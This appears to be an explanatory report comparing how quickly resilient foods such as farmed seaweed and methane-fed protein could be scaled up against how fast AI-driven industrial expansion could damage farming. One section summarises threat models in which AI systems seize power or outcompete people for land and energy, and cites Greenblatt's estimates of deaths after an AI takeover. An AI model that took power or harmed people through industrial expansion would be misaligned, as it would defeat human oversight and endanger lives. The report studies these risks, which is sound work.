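# How fast resilient foods could be scaled up, compared with how fast AI-driven industry could damage farming

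## Resilient foods and the question of speed

Resilient foods are foods, or ways of producing food, that could feed many people after a catastrophe that cripples ordinary farming. Examples include farmed seaweed, protein-rich microbes grown in tanks, protein pressed out of leaves, and sugar made from wood or straw. Researchers have studied them mainly as a response to nuclear war and very large volcanic eruptions.

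Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe another way farming could fail. In their accounts, AI-directed machines build factories, mines and power plants that can build more of themselves. This growth takes the land, changes the climate or diverts the supplies that harvests depend on, without anyone intending to hurt people. Resilient foods would help in that case only if producers could expand them before the harvests and stored food ran out.

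### Why planners study food without farming

Much of the research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded in 2017. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review of the field, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world's food stocks would last about 6 months. But Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, expect smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia to block the sun for 5 to 10 years. ALLFED's researchers focus on producing food during a catastrophe because they think storing enough for everyone for that long would be very expensive and too slow for a catastrophe in the near term, and buying it quickly would push millions more people into malnutrition.

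Most of the estimates of how fast production could grow concern an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which a nuclear war, a large eruption or the impact of an asteroid or comet throws soot, ash or dust into the stratosphere. Rain cannot wash it out at that height, so it stays there for years, reducing sunlight, temperature and rainfall. In the worst year of the most severe nuclear-winter models, the world loses about 90% of its staple crops. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, designed diets for such a case. They assumed 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere and a war in May, when northern food stores are near their yearly low because the harvest has not begun. They cite an estimate that about 75% of humanity would starve without a rapid and effective response.

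García Martínez and colleagues also consider a case in which sunlight is unaffected but the electrical grid or industry fails worldwide. They cite estimates that without synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, farmers would harvest 35% less rice, 37% less wheat, 41% less soya and 48% less maize. An AI-driven industry that outbid farmers for fertiliser and fuel would reduce harvests in the same way, even if the weather stayed normal.

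The review defines a resilient food as one that can feed a significant portion of the world's people and keep up high output while resources are short. Its producers must also be able to expand it before stored food runs out, so speed is part of the definition. Governments have done little to prepare for any of this. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, lists 89 risks but does not consider a global famine, according to Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*.

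### Four foods and what they need

Seaweed has to be grown in the sea, but it grows in weak light. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of their review, list little equipment beyond ropes, buoys, anchors and boats, though the work takes a lot of labour.

Single-cell protein is the dried mass of microbes grown in heated tanks. The microbes considered here feed on natural gas (mostly methane) or on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and they also need ammonia and minerals. The product resembles flour, and people could add it to bread.

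Leaf protein concentrate is protein separated from the fibre of green leaves. To make it, workers grind and press the leaves, clot the protein with heat or acid, then separate and dry it. Most leaves are unsuitable, some contain substances that interfere with nutrition, and the concentrate tends to taste bitter and grassy. Pham and colleagues left it out of their main diets after weighing cost and available calories.

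Making sugar from plant fibre requires wood or straw and a working factory. The factory breaks down cellulose and hemicellulose, which people cannot digest, into digestible sugars.

These foods differ in how much of the modern economy they depend on. ALLFED's *Resilient food solutions* classes farmed seaweed and small-scale leaf pressing as low-tech, and single-cell protein, sugar from wood and industrial leaf protein as high-tech. ALLFED expects most from the high-tech foods if the grid and factories are intact and people can still go to work. Florian Jehn, who has co-written several ALLFED papers, makes a similar distinction in Existential Crunch's *Resilient foods*. He places seaweed among the foods that could survive the loss of either sunlight or infrastructure, and single-cell protein among those that could survive only the loss of sunlight.

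### What "ramp-up time" can mean

Ramp-up time is the time between deciding to scale up a food and reaching a stated level of output. The level matters because output grows gradually, and full supply can come years after first output. First output is when the first new or converted plant or farm delivers food. Full supply is when output covers the whole stated need, such as all of a population's protein or calories.

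The estimates of "after 5 months" for sugar and "2.5–4.5 years" for all protein do not show that sugar could be scaled up six to eleven times faster, because the sugar estimate doesn't specify an amount, while the protein estimate covers the entire need. The comparison is also between calories and protein.

Pham and colleagues had to estimate when each food would become available, and their wording is also vague about amounts. They expect "substantial" seaweed production as soon as 6 months after the disaster, sugar in a "significant amount" at 6 months, and single-cell protein "available" at around one year. This mattered little for their purpose, which was to work out what people could eat together in each period, but readers can't use these descriptions to compare how fast production of each food could grow.

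Estimates of food supply can be misleading if they don't separate protein from calories. Pham and colleagues plan for 2,100 kcal a day for an adult weighing 62 kg. That adult needs very roughly 50 grams of protein a day, which at 4 kcal a gram provides about 200 kcal, a tenth of the total. Protein factories could therefore meet the full need for protein while most of the calories still had to come from other foods. Sugar could supply all the calories, at 525 grams a day, but no protein.

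Resilient foods would also not always have to supply all of the world's calories. García Martínez and colleagues cite modelling of a loss of sunlight in which governments ration food, manage stocks, cut waste and turn animal feed and biofuel crops into food for people. These measures raise the available food from 15% to 51% of the world's calorie needs, leaving about half for new foods to cover. How quickly new foods could do this is poorly known. Jehn writes that clear numbers on scaling up are "hard to come by", and he thinks it unclear how feasible the published estimates are.

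### What the food estimates take for granted

Researchers made these estimates for a sudden shock. A nuclear war would be obvious, so the decision to respond would come soon after it, and Pham and colleagues count their months from the disaster. If harvests declined slowly, the decision could come years after the decline began.

The estimates also assume that industry keeps working. Denkenberger and colleagues say that most infrastructure and industry would still function in a sun-blocking catastrophe. Pham and colleagues also assume existing technology, preparation beforehand and an effective response. García Martínez and colleagues say continued international trade is paramount. Denkenberger co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement on these conditions is not independent confirmation.

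Jehn's model for an effective response is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that scaled up COVID-19 vaccines faster than people had expected. He attributes its success to large budgets, parallel attempts and leaders with the authority to clear obstacles. Such a programme needs a government that can direct factories and materials, and in some of the AI scenarios no government can do that.

### Harm to farming as a side effect

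The worry about AI begins with machines that no longer depend on human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economy in which AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled workers. Machines would extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build factories, power plants and the chips for training the AI that controls the robots. A shortage of workers would then no longer limit growth, and expansion on that scale needs land, energy and raw materials.

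*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In region after region, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops, so owners convert the farmland. Pollution that harms people but not machines rises in some places. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of farming being abandoned, although nobody set out to kill them. The story's dates, including robots taking over the labour force in 2030, are not based on any calculation.

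*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar outcome arising through markets. It argues that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. It adds that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving AI pays better. Farmers could then find no fertiliser or spare parts they can afford.

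Automation would not necessarily harm farming by driving up land rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an automated good whose price falls as productivity rises, alongside a good in fixed supply, such as land. The rent on the fixed good rises exactly when total real spending on the automated good falls, because buyers then have more money left to bid for land. If the lower price leads buyers to spend more on the automated good overall, the rent falls. The model covers only buyers with budgets, so it does not apply to machines that take land without paying.

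Climate is the remaining route. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions an industrial expansion that boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere for energy and material. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. If AI systems have already seized power, he guesses a 25% chance that this expansion kills a high fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't go higher because keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight wish to do so could be enough. It might not be enough if the AI systems were impatient, or if several of them were racing and could not coordinate. One reader replied that he could not put the chance of even slight care above 10–15%.

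In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industry would kill people as a side effect. He argues that people would fight back, and that industry could kill them this way only if they lost all power almost at once. According to The Sociable, the research institute RAND argued in a 2025 study of extinction risk that geoengineering on a scale that threatens extinction could not happen unintentionally. But that argument concerns the mass manufacture of powerful warming gases, and a harvest can fail long before extinction is a risk.

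For food, the main question in these disagreements is who controls industry while harvests fall. Factories for single-cell protein need gas, steel and electricity, which an expanding machine economy would also need. If people could still direct that economy, its robots might build food factories faster than any published estimate allows. Otherwise, estimates that assume industry will cooperate would not apply. Greenblatt also describes an in-between case in which AI systems wreck the biosphere but keep people alive in a shelter, where the AI systems would have to supply the food.

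### Studies that model both

A limited search found no study that models the expansion of resilient foods and AI-driven industrial growth together. Food researchers mention AI, but as a trigger for other disasters. García Martínez and colleagues name AI as a risk factor for infrastructure collapse and nuclear war. Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) list it alongside volcanoes and pandemics in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*. In its 2025 review, ALLFED warns of AI-assisted cybercrime, engineered pathogens and nuclear escalation, but none of the papers it describes concerns industrial growth.

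Denkenberger and colleagues come closest to addressing this question in a 2022 paper on both resilient foods and the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do every human task at least as well as people). They compare how much good a charitable dollar does in each area. Their Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain inputs at random thousands of times, consists of "two independent submodels", one for food shortfalls and one for extinction caused by AI, so AI never causes a food shortfall in the calculation.

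### Three quantities to compare

Without a joint model, the comparison comes down to ramp-up time, the months of food in reserve, and the time over which harvests fall. Simple bookkeeping connects them. Let R be the reserves in months of rationed eating, h the harvest and r the output of resilient food, both as shares of what people need. The store left after t months is

S(t) = R + ∫₀ᵗ (h(u) + r(u) − 1) du

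and famine begins, even with perfect sharing, once S reaches zero.

If reserves (R) cover 6 months of need and the harvest drops overnight to 10% of need, the reserves run out after 6.7 months without new food. If a new food's first output came at month 5, production would have to climb to the missing 90% of need by about month 8. A food that first appeared in month 7 would come too late, however large its eventual output.

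Suppose instead that the harvest falls in a straight line from the whole need to nothing over D months. With no response, the store lasts √(2RD) months, which is 12 months if the decline takes one year and about 38 months if it takes ten. In the ten-year case, the harvest still covers about two-thirds of need when the store runs out. Producers would have more than three years to prepare to fill a gap of one-third, which is far easier than responding to an overnight collapse. They would have that much time only if somebody ordered the first production plants at the start of the decline, when the harvest was barely below normal and the stores were still full.

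## Ocean growth models: how fast seaweed farming could expand

The bookkeeping above needs a value for r, the output of new food in each month after harvests fail. Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, estimated one for seaweed by simulating its growth across the world's oceans. They think farmers could raise production to the equivalent of 45% of world food demand in about 9 to 14 months, using a small fraction of the ocean's surface. The main limit in their results is how fast people can build farms.

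### The plant and the sea after a war

The simulated crop is *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, a red seaweed. The growth model is empirical, meaning researchers fitted it to measurements of the plant instead of deriving growth from its chemistry. Jehn and colleagues ran it on climate simulations of nuclear winter to get a growth rate for each patch of sea. In the most severe case, they assumed the same 150 million tonnes of soot as Pham and colleagues.

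Light limits seaweed growth less than one might expect. Michael Roleda, a co-author at the University of the Philippines, told the journalist Alladin Diega that some seaweeds reach their fastest photosynthesis at 50–100 micromoles of photons (a measure of light intensity). A cloudless tropical noon provides almost 2,000, so those species need only about 2.5–5% of full noon light to reach that rate. The margin would be smaller in the morning, in the evening and on cloudy days.

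Temperature determines where the crop can grow. Cheryl Harrison, another co-author, points out in LSU's *Seaweed may be the key to feeding the world during nuclear winter* (2024) that the sea cools more slowly than the land. She also led *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022), which simulated the oceans under the same amount of soot. In that simulation, the sea surface cools by nearly 6°C on average, according to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union. *Gracilaria tikvahiae* tolerates 20–30°C, so tropical water that starts at 27°C would stay within its range, but much of the water further from the equator would not. China grows more than half of the world's seaweed today, but its yields would fall sharply.

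Jehn and colleagues also found that seaweed grows faster after a larger war, because cooling makes the upper ocean mix more deeply, which brings up nutrients from below. In Harrison's simulation, however, lack of light cuts the growth of all marine plant life by more than half worldwide. The difference is partly geographic, since productivity rises in the tropics and subtropics, according to North Carolina Sea Grant's *how would a nuclear war affect our climate and oceans*. Another likely reason is that deeper mixing carries drifting plankton down into the dark, while ropes hold seaweed near the surface. With less competition from plankton, more nutrients remain for the seaweed.

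Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *Seaweed cultivation*, used growth rates from the 2024 simulation to estimate the cost of seaweed farming. The rates vary widely, reaching around 5–15% a day in the best quarter of the sea areas they considered and exceeding 20% in a few spots. They call the simulation the only published estimate of seaweed growth after a loss of sunlight. Their paper shares several authors with it and takes its growth rates as given, so it doesn't test them.

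### Why farm building sets the pace

Seaweed that grows by a fraction g each day multiplies F-fold in

t = ln F / ln(1 + g)

days, as long as there is always free rope for it to grow on.

| Growth per day | Days to double | Days to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 142 |
| 10% | 7 | 73 |
| 15% | 5 | 49 |

The expansion that Jehn and colleagues describe would require a harvest roughly 320 times as large as in 2019. Supplying 45% of the world's calorie needs, at 2,100 kcal a day for each of 8 billion people, would take about 1.25 billion tonnes of dry seaweed a year, if a kilogram holds 2,232 kcal as Hinge and colleagues assume. Dry matter is about 11% of the fresh plant, so this equals some 11 billion tonnes wet, compared with about 35 million tonnes harvested in 2019. Seaweed growing 10% a day could multiply 320-fold in 61 days, far less than the 9 to 14 months that Jehn and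 colleagues estimate.

This calculation overestimates growth, however, because crowded seaweed shades itself. Hinge and colleagues assume that farmers stock each hectare with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed and harvest when it reaches 36 tonnes. They calculate that this tripling takes about 29 days in water where seaweed grows 15% a day. Without shading, it would take 8. A thousandfold increase requires six or seven triplings, which would take about six months if every harvest were used as new seed. If a fifth of the crop were lost each time, it would take between seven and eight months. In water that supports only 5% growth a day, one tripling takes 96 days and a thousandfold increase takes about 20 months.

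Seaweed's growth rate therefore limits expansion much more than the 73-day figure suggests, though still less than construction does. Farmers could avoid most of the growth delay by growing seed in the waters where seaweed grows fastest and planting it thinly, but thin planting takes more rope for the same weight of seaweed, which adds to the construction needed.

The equipment is simple, but farmers would need an enormous amount of it. In the podcast interview *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, Denkenberger, a co-author of the simulation, said the main constraint was twisting fibre into rope. His team found that the world would need about 300 times its present capacity to do this. He added that the process is simple, which suggests that factories could expand it quickly but doesn't show how quickly.

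García Martínez and colleagues take yields of 900–3,300 dry tonnes per square kilometre a year from the simulation. At those yields, growing 1.25 billion tonnes would take 380,000 to 1.4 million square kilometres. That is at most 0.4% of the ocean, but the world's seaweed farms covered only about 1,600 square kilometres in 2015. Even at the highest yield, building enough farms in 14 months would mean adding the whole 2015 area about every two days, far faster than the seaweed industry has ever grown.

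How much food seaweed supplies early on would also depend on how construction speeds up. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from today's harvest to 45% of food demand in month 9, it would double about every 33 days and cover only 6–7% of demand at month 6. If builders instead worked at a constant pace from the first day and reached the same level in month 9, seaweed could cover 30% at month 6, which would leave people living on stored food far better off. That would require rope, boats and crews to be ready in advance.

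### From 70% to 45%

A year before the paper appeared, a conference abstract by the same group, *Seaweed as a resilient food solution in nuclear winter* (Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, 2023), gave a higher figure, with production reaching the equivalent of 70% of the world's calorie demand. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, the Philippine institute UP MSI's announcement of the published study, still gives about 70% within 7 to 13 months.

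Neither abstract explains the change. Both describe the same species, the same kind of model and the same finding about severe wars, so a revision of the plant's biology is not the obvious cause. A more useful clue is a graph that García Martínez and colleagues reproduce from the published paper. Its caption describes a run "optimized for meeting an equivalent of 45%" of food demand on average over ten years. The 45% was a target for the simulated farms, and it depended on how much seaweed the researchers thought the world could use. The 2024 abstract also says the seaweed would go to food, animal feed and biofuels, which the 2023 abstract does not mention. A lower estimate of how much seaweed these uses could absorb would explain the drop, but this is an inference.

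University of Canterbury's *Seaweed's surprising role in disaster resilience* (2025) gives a still lower figure, with production equivalent to 25% of food demand for under US$1 per dry kilogram. This figure is lower for a different reason, as it comes from the cost study, which counts only shallow water near ports. It limits how much seaweed would be affordable and doesn't revise how fast farms could expand.

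### What the 45% would feed

People would eat only part of this seaweed. ALLFED's summary of the study, *Growing Seaweed to Feed the World During Disasters*, lists 15% for food, 10% for feed and 50% for biofuels. These percentages can't be added together because each refers to a different total. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Post-apocalyptic farming?* (2024), seaweed would replace 15% of the food people now eat, 10% of what farm animals eat and 50% of current biofuel production.

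Direct eating supplies 15 of the 45 points, which leaves 30 for feed and fuel. It is hard to see how crops alone could account for those 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite figures showing that 36% of the world's crop calories go to animal feed and 9% to other uses, such as biofuel. On those figures, a tenth of the feed and half of the fuel crops would equal about 10–13% of human needs. Adding the 15 points from direct eating gives a total of 25–28%. The gap would narrow if the 45 points also included the grass and straw that cattle eat, which people can't digest.

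A larger difficulty is that seaweed used as feed or fuel helps hungry people only by freeing grain for them to eat. The emergency plans described earlier already redirect feed and biofuel crops to people, so if governments had carried out those plans, seaweed would free no more grain. In a severe nuclear winter, there would be few such crops to begin with. Seaweed might still feed some cattle or fuel some vehicles, but only the 15% can be counted on as food, unless processing makes more of the seaweed edible.

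### Why people could not live on seaweed

Getting all 2,100 kcal from seaweed would mean eating about 940 grams dried, or 8.5 kilograms fresh, every day. Iodine becomes a problem at much smaller amounts. The thyroid gland needs iodine, but too much disrupts it. *Innovative Ultrasound-Assisted Approaches towards Reduction of Heavy Metals and Iodine* gives 150 micrograms a day as an adequate intake for adults and 600 as the tolerable upper limit. It adds that people in Japan get an estimated 1,000–3,000 micrograms a day from seaweed, so many of them already exceed the limit.

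UP MSI's estimate that iodine limits seaweed to 10–15% of the human diet looks generous. For an adult, 15% of calories means about 140 grams of dry seaweed a day. *Emergence of Seaweed and Seaweed-Containing Foods in the UK* found a median of 110 micrograms of iodine per gram in products whose labels allowed an estimate. At that concentration, 140 grams would contain about 15,000 micrograms, some 25 times the daily upper limit. To stay within the limit, the seaweed could contain no more than about 4 micrograms of iodine per gram.

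The iodine risk depends heavily on the species. Genetic Literacy Project calls the simulated crop kelp, which would be a much worse choice than *Gracilaria* because 5 grams of kelp can contain 22,000 micrograms of iodine, according to *Iodine and plant-based diets*. Boiling or blanching removes a good deal of the iodine, but Hinge and colleagues warn that it can also remove nutrients, and it would add a processing step for every tonne. A population facing starvation might reasonably accept some thyroid disease, and the 10–15% figure makes more sense as that compromise than as a safe level.

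Fibre is the other obstacle. *An overview on the nutritional and bioactive components of green seaweeds* reports that fibre makes up 38–41% of the dry weight of one green species. If *Gracilaria* were similar, 140 grams would contain about 55 grams of fibre, compared with a recommended daily intake of 25–35 grams. Digesting it depends on gut bacteria that are more common in East Asia than elsewhere. People without them would get less than the 2,232 kcal per kilogram assumed in the calculations. Hinge and colleagues expect people to take up seaweed more slowly where it is unfamiliar, including parts of Africa, although Nigeria and Angola are among the countries with the most low-cost potential.

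Seaweed is a better source of protein than of calories. The species is 10–19% protein by dry weight, so 140 grams would supply 14–27 grams of protein, between a quarter and a half of an adult's daily need. In a diet based on sugar, that protein could matter more than the seaweed's calories.

### Seed, workers, storms and dryers

Growth simulations show where seaweed could grow once it is on a rope, but not whether there would be enough healthy seed to start with. Hinge and colleagues calculate that supplying a tenth of the world's calories would take 15 million hectares. Stocking that area at 12 tonnes per hectare would require 180 million tonnes of wet seaweed, five times the 2019 harvest of all species. A smaller initial stock would cause only a short delay, because starting with a tenth as much adds just 24 days at 10% daily growth. Poor stock is harder to fix. Ocean Visions' *Seaweed-Based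 Products for Decarbonization*, a plan for expanding the industry in peacetime, warns that there are too few fast-growing strains, and that the common commercial seaweeds are committed to existing uses and have suffered from climate stress and poor genetic management.

Labour could also limit how fast seaweed farming expands. The cheapest farms in the cost study copy Indonesian floating plots, where people work by hand from small boats for about 2,500 hours per hectare each year, a little more than one full-time job. Producing a tenth of the world's calories this way would take about 16 million workers. García Martínez and colleagues say that inexperienced crews can set up simple rope systems fairly quickly, but they call for pilot tests of rapid deployment at scale. Machines cut the work to 65 hours per hectare but raise the initial cost from about $4,000 to $124,000.

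The calculations include storms only in a flat 20% deduction, which also covers grazing animals and losses at harvest. A storm that tore up a region's farms in month 7 would do more damage than a steady loss of the same average size, because it would also destroy the seed for the next round of planting.

Drying may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Fresh seaweed is nearly 90% water, and under the conditions that Hinge and colleagues assume, the air in most high-yield areas would be too humid to dry it. Fuel-fired dryers would need about 350 million tonnes of coal a year to dry enough seaweed for a tenth of the world's calories. The world mines around 9 billion tonnes a year, so there is enough fuel, but it is less certain that there would be enough dryers. An industrial dryer of the kind they describe costs nearly $7 million and handles about 44,000 dry tonnes a year, so 250 million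 tonnes would take more than 5,600 dryers. Farmers could avoid some of this industrial drying by feeding wet seaweed to nearby animals, or by using simple wood-fired kilns at a higher cost.

The cheapest growing areas are in a few tropical countries, so feeding the rest of the world would depend on trade. Investment would also have to come from abroad. Reaching the output that Hinge and colleagues assign to Madagascar, for example, would cost 166% of its annual GDP. Their cost calculation assumes one year of construction before six years of production. If dryers took that full year to arrive, dried seaweed for people would not be available before month 12, although farms could supply wet seaweed as animal feed sooner.

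## Engineering estimates: how fast protein factories could be built

At the 15% ceiling, seaweed would supply at most half of an adult's protein. Single-cell protein could supply the rest in any weather, but only once its factories are built. Output in the first year or two therefore depends on how long each plant takes to build and how many can be built at once.

*Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) estimates that protein factories could reach full output in about 13 months in an emergency effort, using a general formula that converts a plant's price into a building time. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) estimates 22 to 29 months, using a schedule of every step with delivery times quoted by equipment makers.

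### From natural gas to powder

Methane gives bacteria such as *Methylococcus capsulatus* both energy and carbon. Besides the gas, ammonia and minerals, operators have to supply oxygen, and the tanks run continuously. In the reaction that García Martínez and colleagues use, the first formula after the arrow stands for a simplified bacterial cell:

CH₄ + 1.45 O₂ + 0.10 NH₃ → 0.52 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.48 CO₂ + 1.69 H₂O

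A kilogram of methane yields about 0.8 kilograms of dry cells. Only half of the methane's carbon ends up in the cells, because the bacteria burn the rest. This burning takes 3.6 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of cells, so the plant needs its own unit for separating oxygen from air. The burning also releases a lot of heat, so the plant needs large chillers.

The liquid leaving the tank is 97–99% water. Centrifuges remove most of the water, and a homogeniser breaks the cells open to make them easier to digest. A spray dryer then turns the paste, which is still about 80% water, into powder. Drying takes 5.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, more than the total for growing the cells, centrifuging them and separating the oxygen.

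A factory making protein for people also has to remove nucleic acids, mostly RNA, which make up 8–12% of the dry weight of these bacteria. The body turns part of them into uric acid. *Turning Waste into Taste*, a review of foods made from by-products, lists gout and kidney stones among the possible results. García Martínez and colleagues put the safe limit for an adult at 4 grams of nucleic acids a day. About 45 grams of untreated bacterial powder contains that much but supplies at most 59% of the 60 grams of protein a day in their plan.

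To let people eat more, operators can briefly hold the cells at 60–70°C. The heat activates enzymes in the cells that cut up RNA, and the fragments leak into the surrounding liquid, which the plant removes. This step need not delay the first deliveries. If early plants supplied a tenth of the world's protein and governments shared it evenly, each person would eat about 9 grams of powder a day, containing roughly 1 gram of nucleic acids. How well people absorb the protein is a bigger unknown. García Martínez and colleagues found no published human studies, only fish studies that suggest the bacteria are highly digestible.

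### From the price of a plant to a ramp-up

The 2022 estimate starts with a cost projection from Unibio, a Danish company that develops the process. Unibio expected a plant making 108,000 tonnes a year to cost $251 million. Removing nucleic acids reduces the output to 100,800 tonnes. Adding the oxygen unit and updating to 2020 prices raises the cost to $329 million, or $481 million with round-the-clock construction.

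García Martínez and colleagues then set a budget of $489 billion a year, which is what the world's chemical, power, paper, utility and beverage companies spend on new facilities and equipment. They used this spending to represent the builders, materials and equipment makers that could switch to protein plants. They left out other industries because they were unsure whether their workers could retrain fast enough. At $481 million per plant, the budget would pay for about 1,020 plants a year.

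The building time comes from a regression that Martin, Burrows and Pegg published in 2006, which relates the duration of past projects to the logarithm of their cost. It gives 87 weeks. Round-the-clock construction cuts this to 32%, or about 27 weeks. A normal schedule uses 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so continuous shifts provide 4.2 times as many. But according to Richards, output per hour falls by about 25%, because each shift has to take over the previous one's work. Construction therefore goes about 3.15 times as fast, which is where the 32% comes from.

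The timetable also assumes that construction starts 4 weeks after the disaster, which is how long complex industries took to switch to making needed supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It assumes that each finished plant then runs at half capacity for about 22 weeks while its operators bring it up to full production.

These numbers are enough to reconstruct the main result. About 530 plants would be ready in week 31, so production would start in month 7. At half capacity, they would supply 7–11% of the world's protein need, which is the figure García Martínez and colleagues give for the end of the first year. They would supply only about 2% of the world's calorie need. Within weeks of the end of that year, the first plants would reach full capacity and a second wave would open. Meeting the world's full protein need would take 2.5–4.5 years, with a best estimate of 3.5.

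The range of 2.5–4.5 years understates the uncertainty because it reflects only how much of the powder is protein, from 80% down to 50%, while the budget, the price of a plant and the building time stay fixed. The budget affects the timeline far more. With unlimited money and materials, all the plants could be built at once and reach full output in about 13 months, at a cost of $1.2–1.9 trillion. An earlier rough estimate by two of the same researchers was that methane protein would cover all of the world's calories after about 6 months. Under the budget limit, reaching that level would take 10 years.

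The limit also creates a trade-off between building round the clock and building more plants. The same $489 billion would pay for almost 1,500 plants a year at the ordinary pace, so slower construction would eventually produce more food, but it would produce none for the first 21 months.

Raw materials would be less of a problem. Meeting the world's protein need would take 12.5–25% of its natural gas and 26% of its ammonia. Gas that oil producers now burn off, vent or pump back underground could supply 56–100% of the methane. After a nuclear war, fertiliser factories could supply the ammonia because they would have lost most of their customers.

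### Why hydrogen would be slower

García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2020), in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation*, applied the same method to bacteria that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, with the same budget and the same 32%. They estimated that factories growing these bacteria could supply 3–10% of the world's protein need after one year and all of it in 3–10 years. ALLFED's summary of the paper gives "within six years".

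The delay comes mainly from the cost of making hydrogen. Methane plants can draw on existing gas wells, but hydrogen plants need electrolysers, which split water with electricity, or gasifiers, which make hydrogen from coal. Electrolysis also needs a separate supply of carbon dioxide, which in the most expensive version is captured from the air. With round-the-clock construction, a hydrogen plant would cost between $563 million and $1.24 billion, so the $489 billion budget would buy about 390 to 870 a year. The methane estimate is based on spending the same money, so the two outputs can't be added together.

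The hydrogen study also lists platinum as a barrier to electrolysis, but its figure appears to be a thousand times too high. It estimates that supplying all of the world's calories would require nearly 600,000 tonnes, compared with reserves of 69,000 tonnes. Its inputs are $8 of material per kilowatt of electrolyser, most of it platinum, and a platinum price of $1,500 per troy ounce, which works out to at most 0.17 grams per kilowatt. On the study's energy figures, the plants would need about 3.5 billion kilowatts of electrolysers, and so roughly 600 tonnes of platinum, or three years of mining. Supplying only protein would require less than one year's production.

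Electricity is a more serious obstacle. Meeting the protein need through electrolysis would take 30–48% of the electricity the world uses. García Martínez and colleagues therefore expect that any large effort would rely mostly on coal. That would require 2,400–3,900 gasification plants, but the world had only about 700 gasification units.

Planned peacetime growth is much slower. *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity* (Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an expansion that starts in 2028 and reaches 30 million tonnes of hydrogen-based protein a year by 2050, about a sixth of the protein people need. The researchers work at LUT University in Finland and the protein company Solar Foods, so they have no obvious reason to play down the prospects.

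### A schedule built from delivery times

Richards asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and trade stopped, but industry stayed intact. He did the work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, with Synonym Bio, which finances and develops biomanufacturing plants. Synonym's engineers listed the equipment for a plant making about 100,000 tonnes a year and asked US manufacturers how long the major items would take to deliver. They then combined those times with design, permits, buying the site, construction and testing in one schedule. Richards wrote most of the report in late 2023 and posted it in October 2025, so the delivery times may be out of date.

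The schedule is almost 50 months for the first plant of its kind and about 42 for a team that can learn from an earlier one. Richards estimates that emergency measures would shorten these to 28.8 and 22.4 months. He also put the plant's price into two general formulas. The one for industrial buildings gives 16 months, and the one for chemical plants gives 24. He considers the projects those formulas are based on less complicated than a gas fermentation plant.

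| Method | Ordinary pace (months) | Emergency pace (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for industrial buildings, construction only | 16 | not estimated |
| Formula for chemical plants, construction only | 24 | not estimated |
| Price and formula (2022 methane study), to full output | 27 | about 13 |
| Synonym schedule, first plant, to full output | almost 50 | 28.8 |
| Synonym schedule, repeat plant, to full output | about 42 | 22.4 |

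### Which steps resist speeding up

Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas, which estimate construction time from price alone. Synonym's plant costs about $752 million, more than twice as much as the one in the methane study, yet the formula for chemical plants gives it only about four more months of construction. The formulas also leave out delivery times for specific equipment, such as a tank or dryer that takes a year to arrive.

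The larger difference is in how the two methods treat faster construction. In the methane study, round-the-clock work shortens the entire building time and saves 60 weeks, or about 14 months. In Synonym's schedule, many steps run in parallel, so shortening one often just means waiting for another. Richards calculated how much each measure would save on its own:

| Measure | Months saved, first plant | Months saved, repeat plant |
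|---|---|---|
| Waive permits | 0 | 0.7 |
| Cut site selection and negotiations by two-thirds | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cut engineering time by a quarter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Halve delivery times for slow equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Cut construction time by two-thirds | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Halve testing time | 0 | 1.1 |
| Speed up the start of production | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| All of these together | 20.7 | 19.6 |

Cutting construction time by two-thirds, nearly the same speed-up as in the methane study, saves less than 3 months on a first plant. Faster deliveries save nothing on their own, since other steps still delay the plant. Together, the measures save far more than the sum of their separate savings, which is only 9 months for a first plant and 14 for a repeat.

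A government could waive permits by decree, but that would save less than a month. Engineering, equipment, construction, testing and the gradual start of production take up most of the schedule, and several of these steps depend on more than labour on site. Operators have to grow the bacteria in progressively larger tanks before they can fill the main ones. To save time, Richards assumes they would start this before other parts of the plant were complete and tested. He also assumes less thorough checks. These would add risk because the process puts methane and oxygen in the same vessel, where they can explode.

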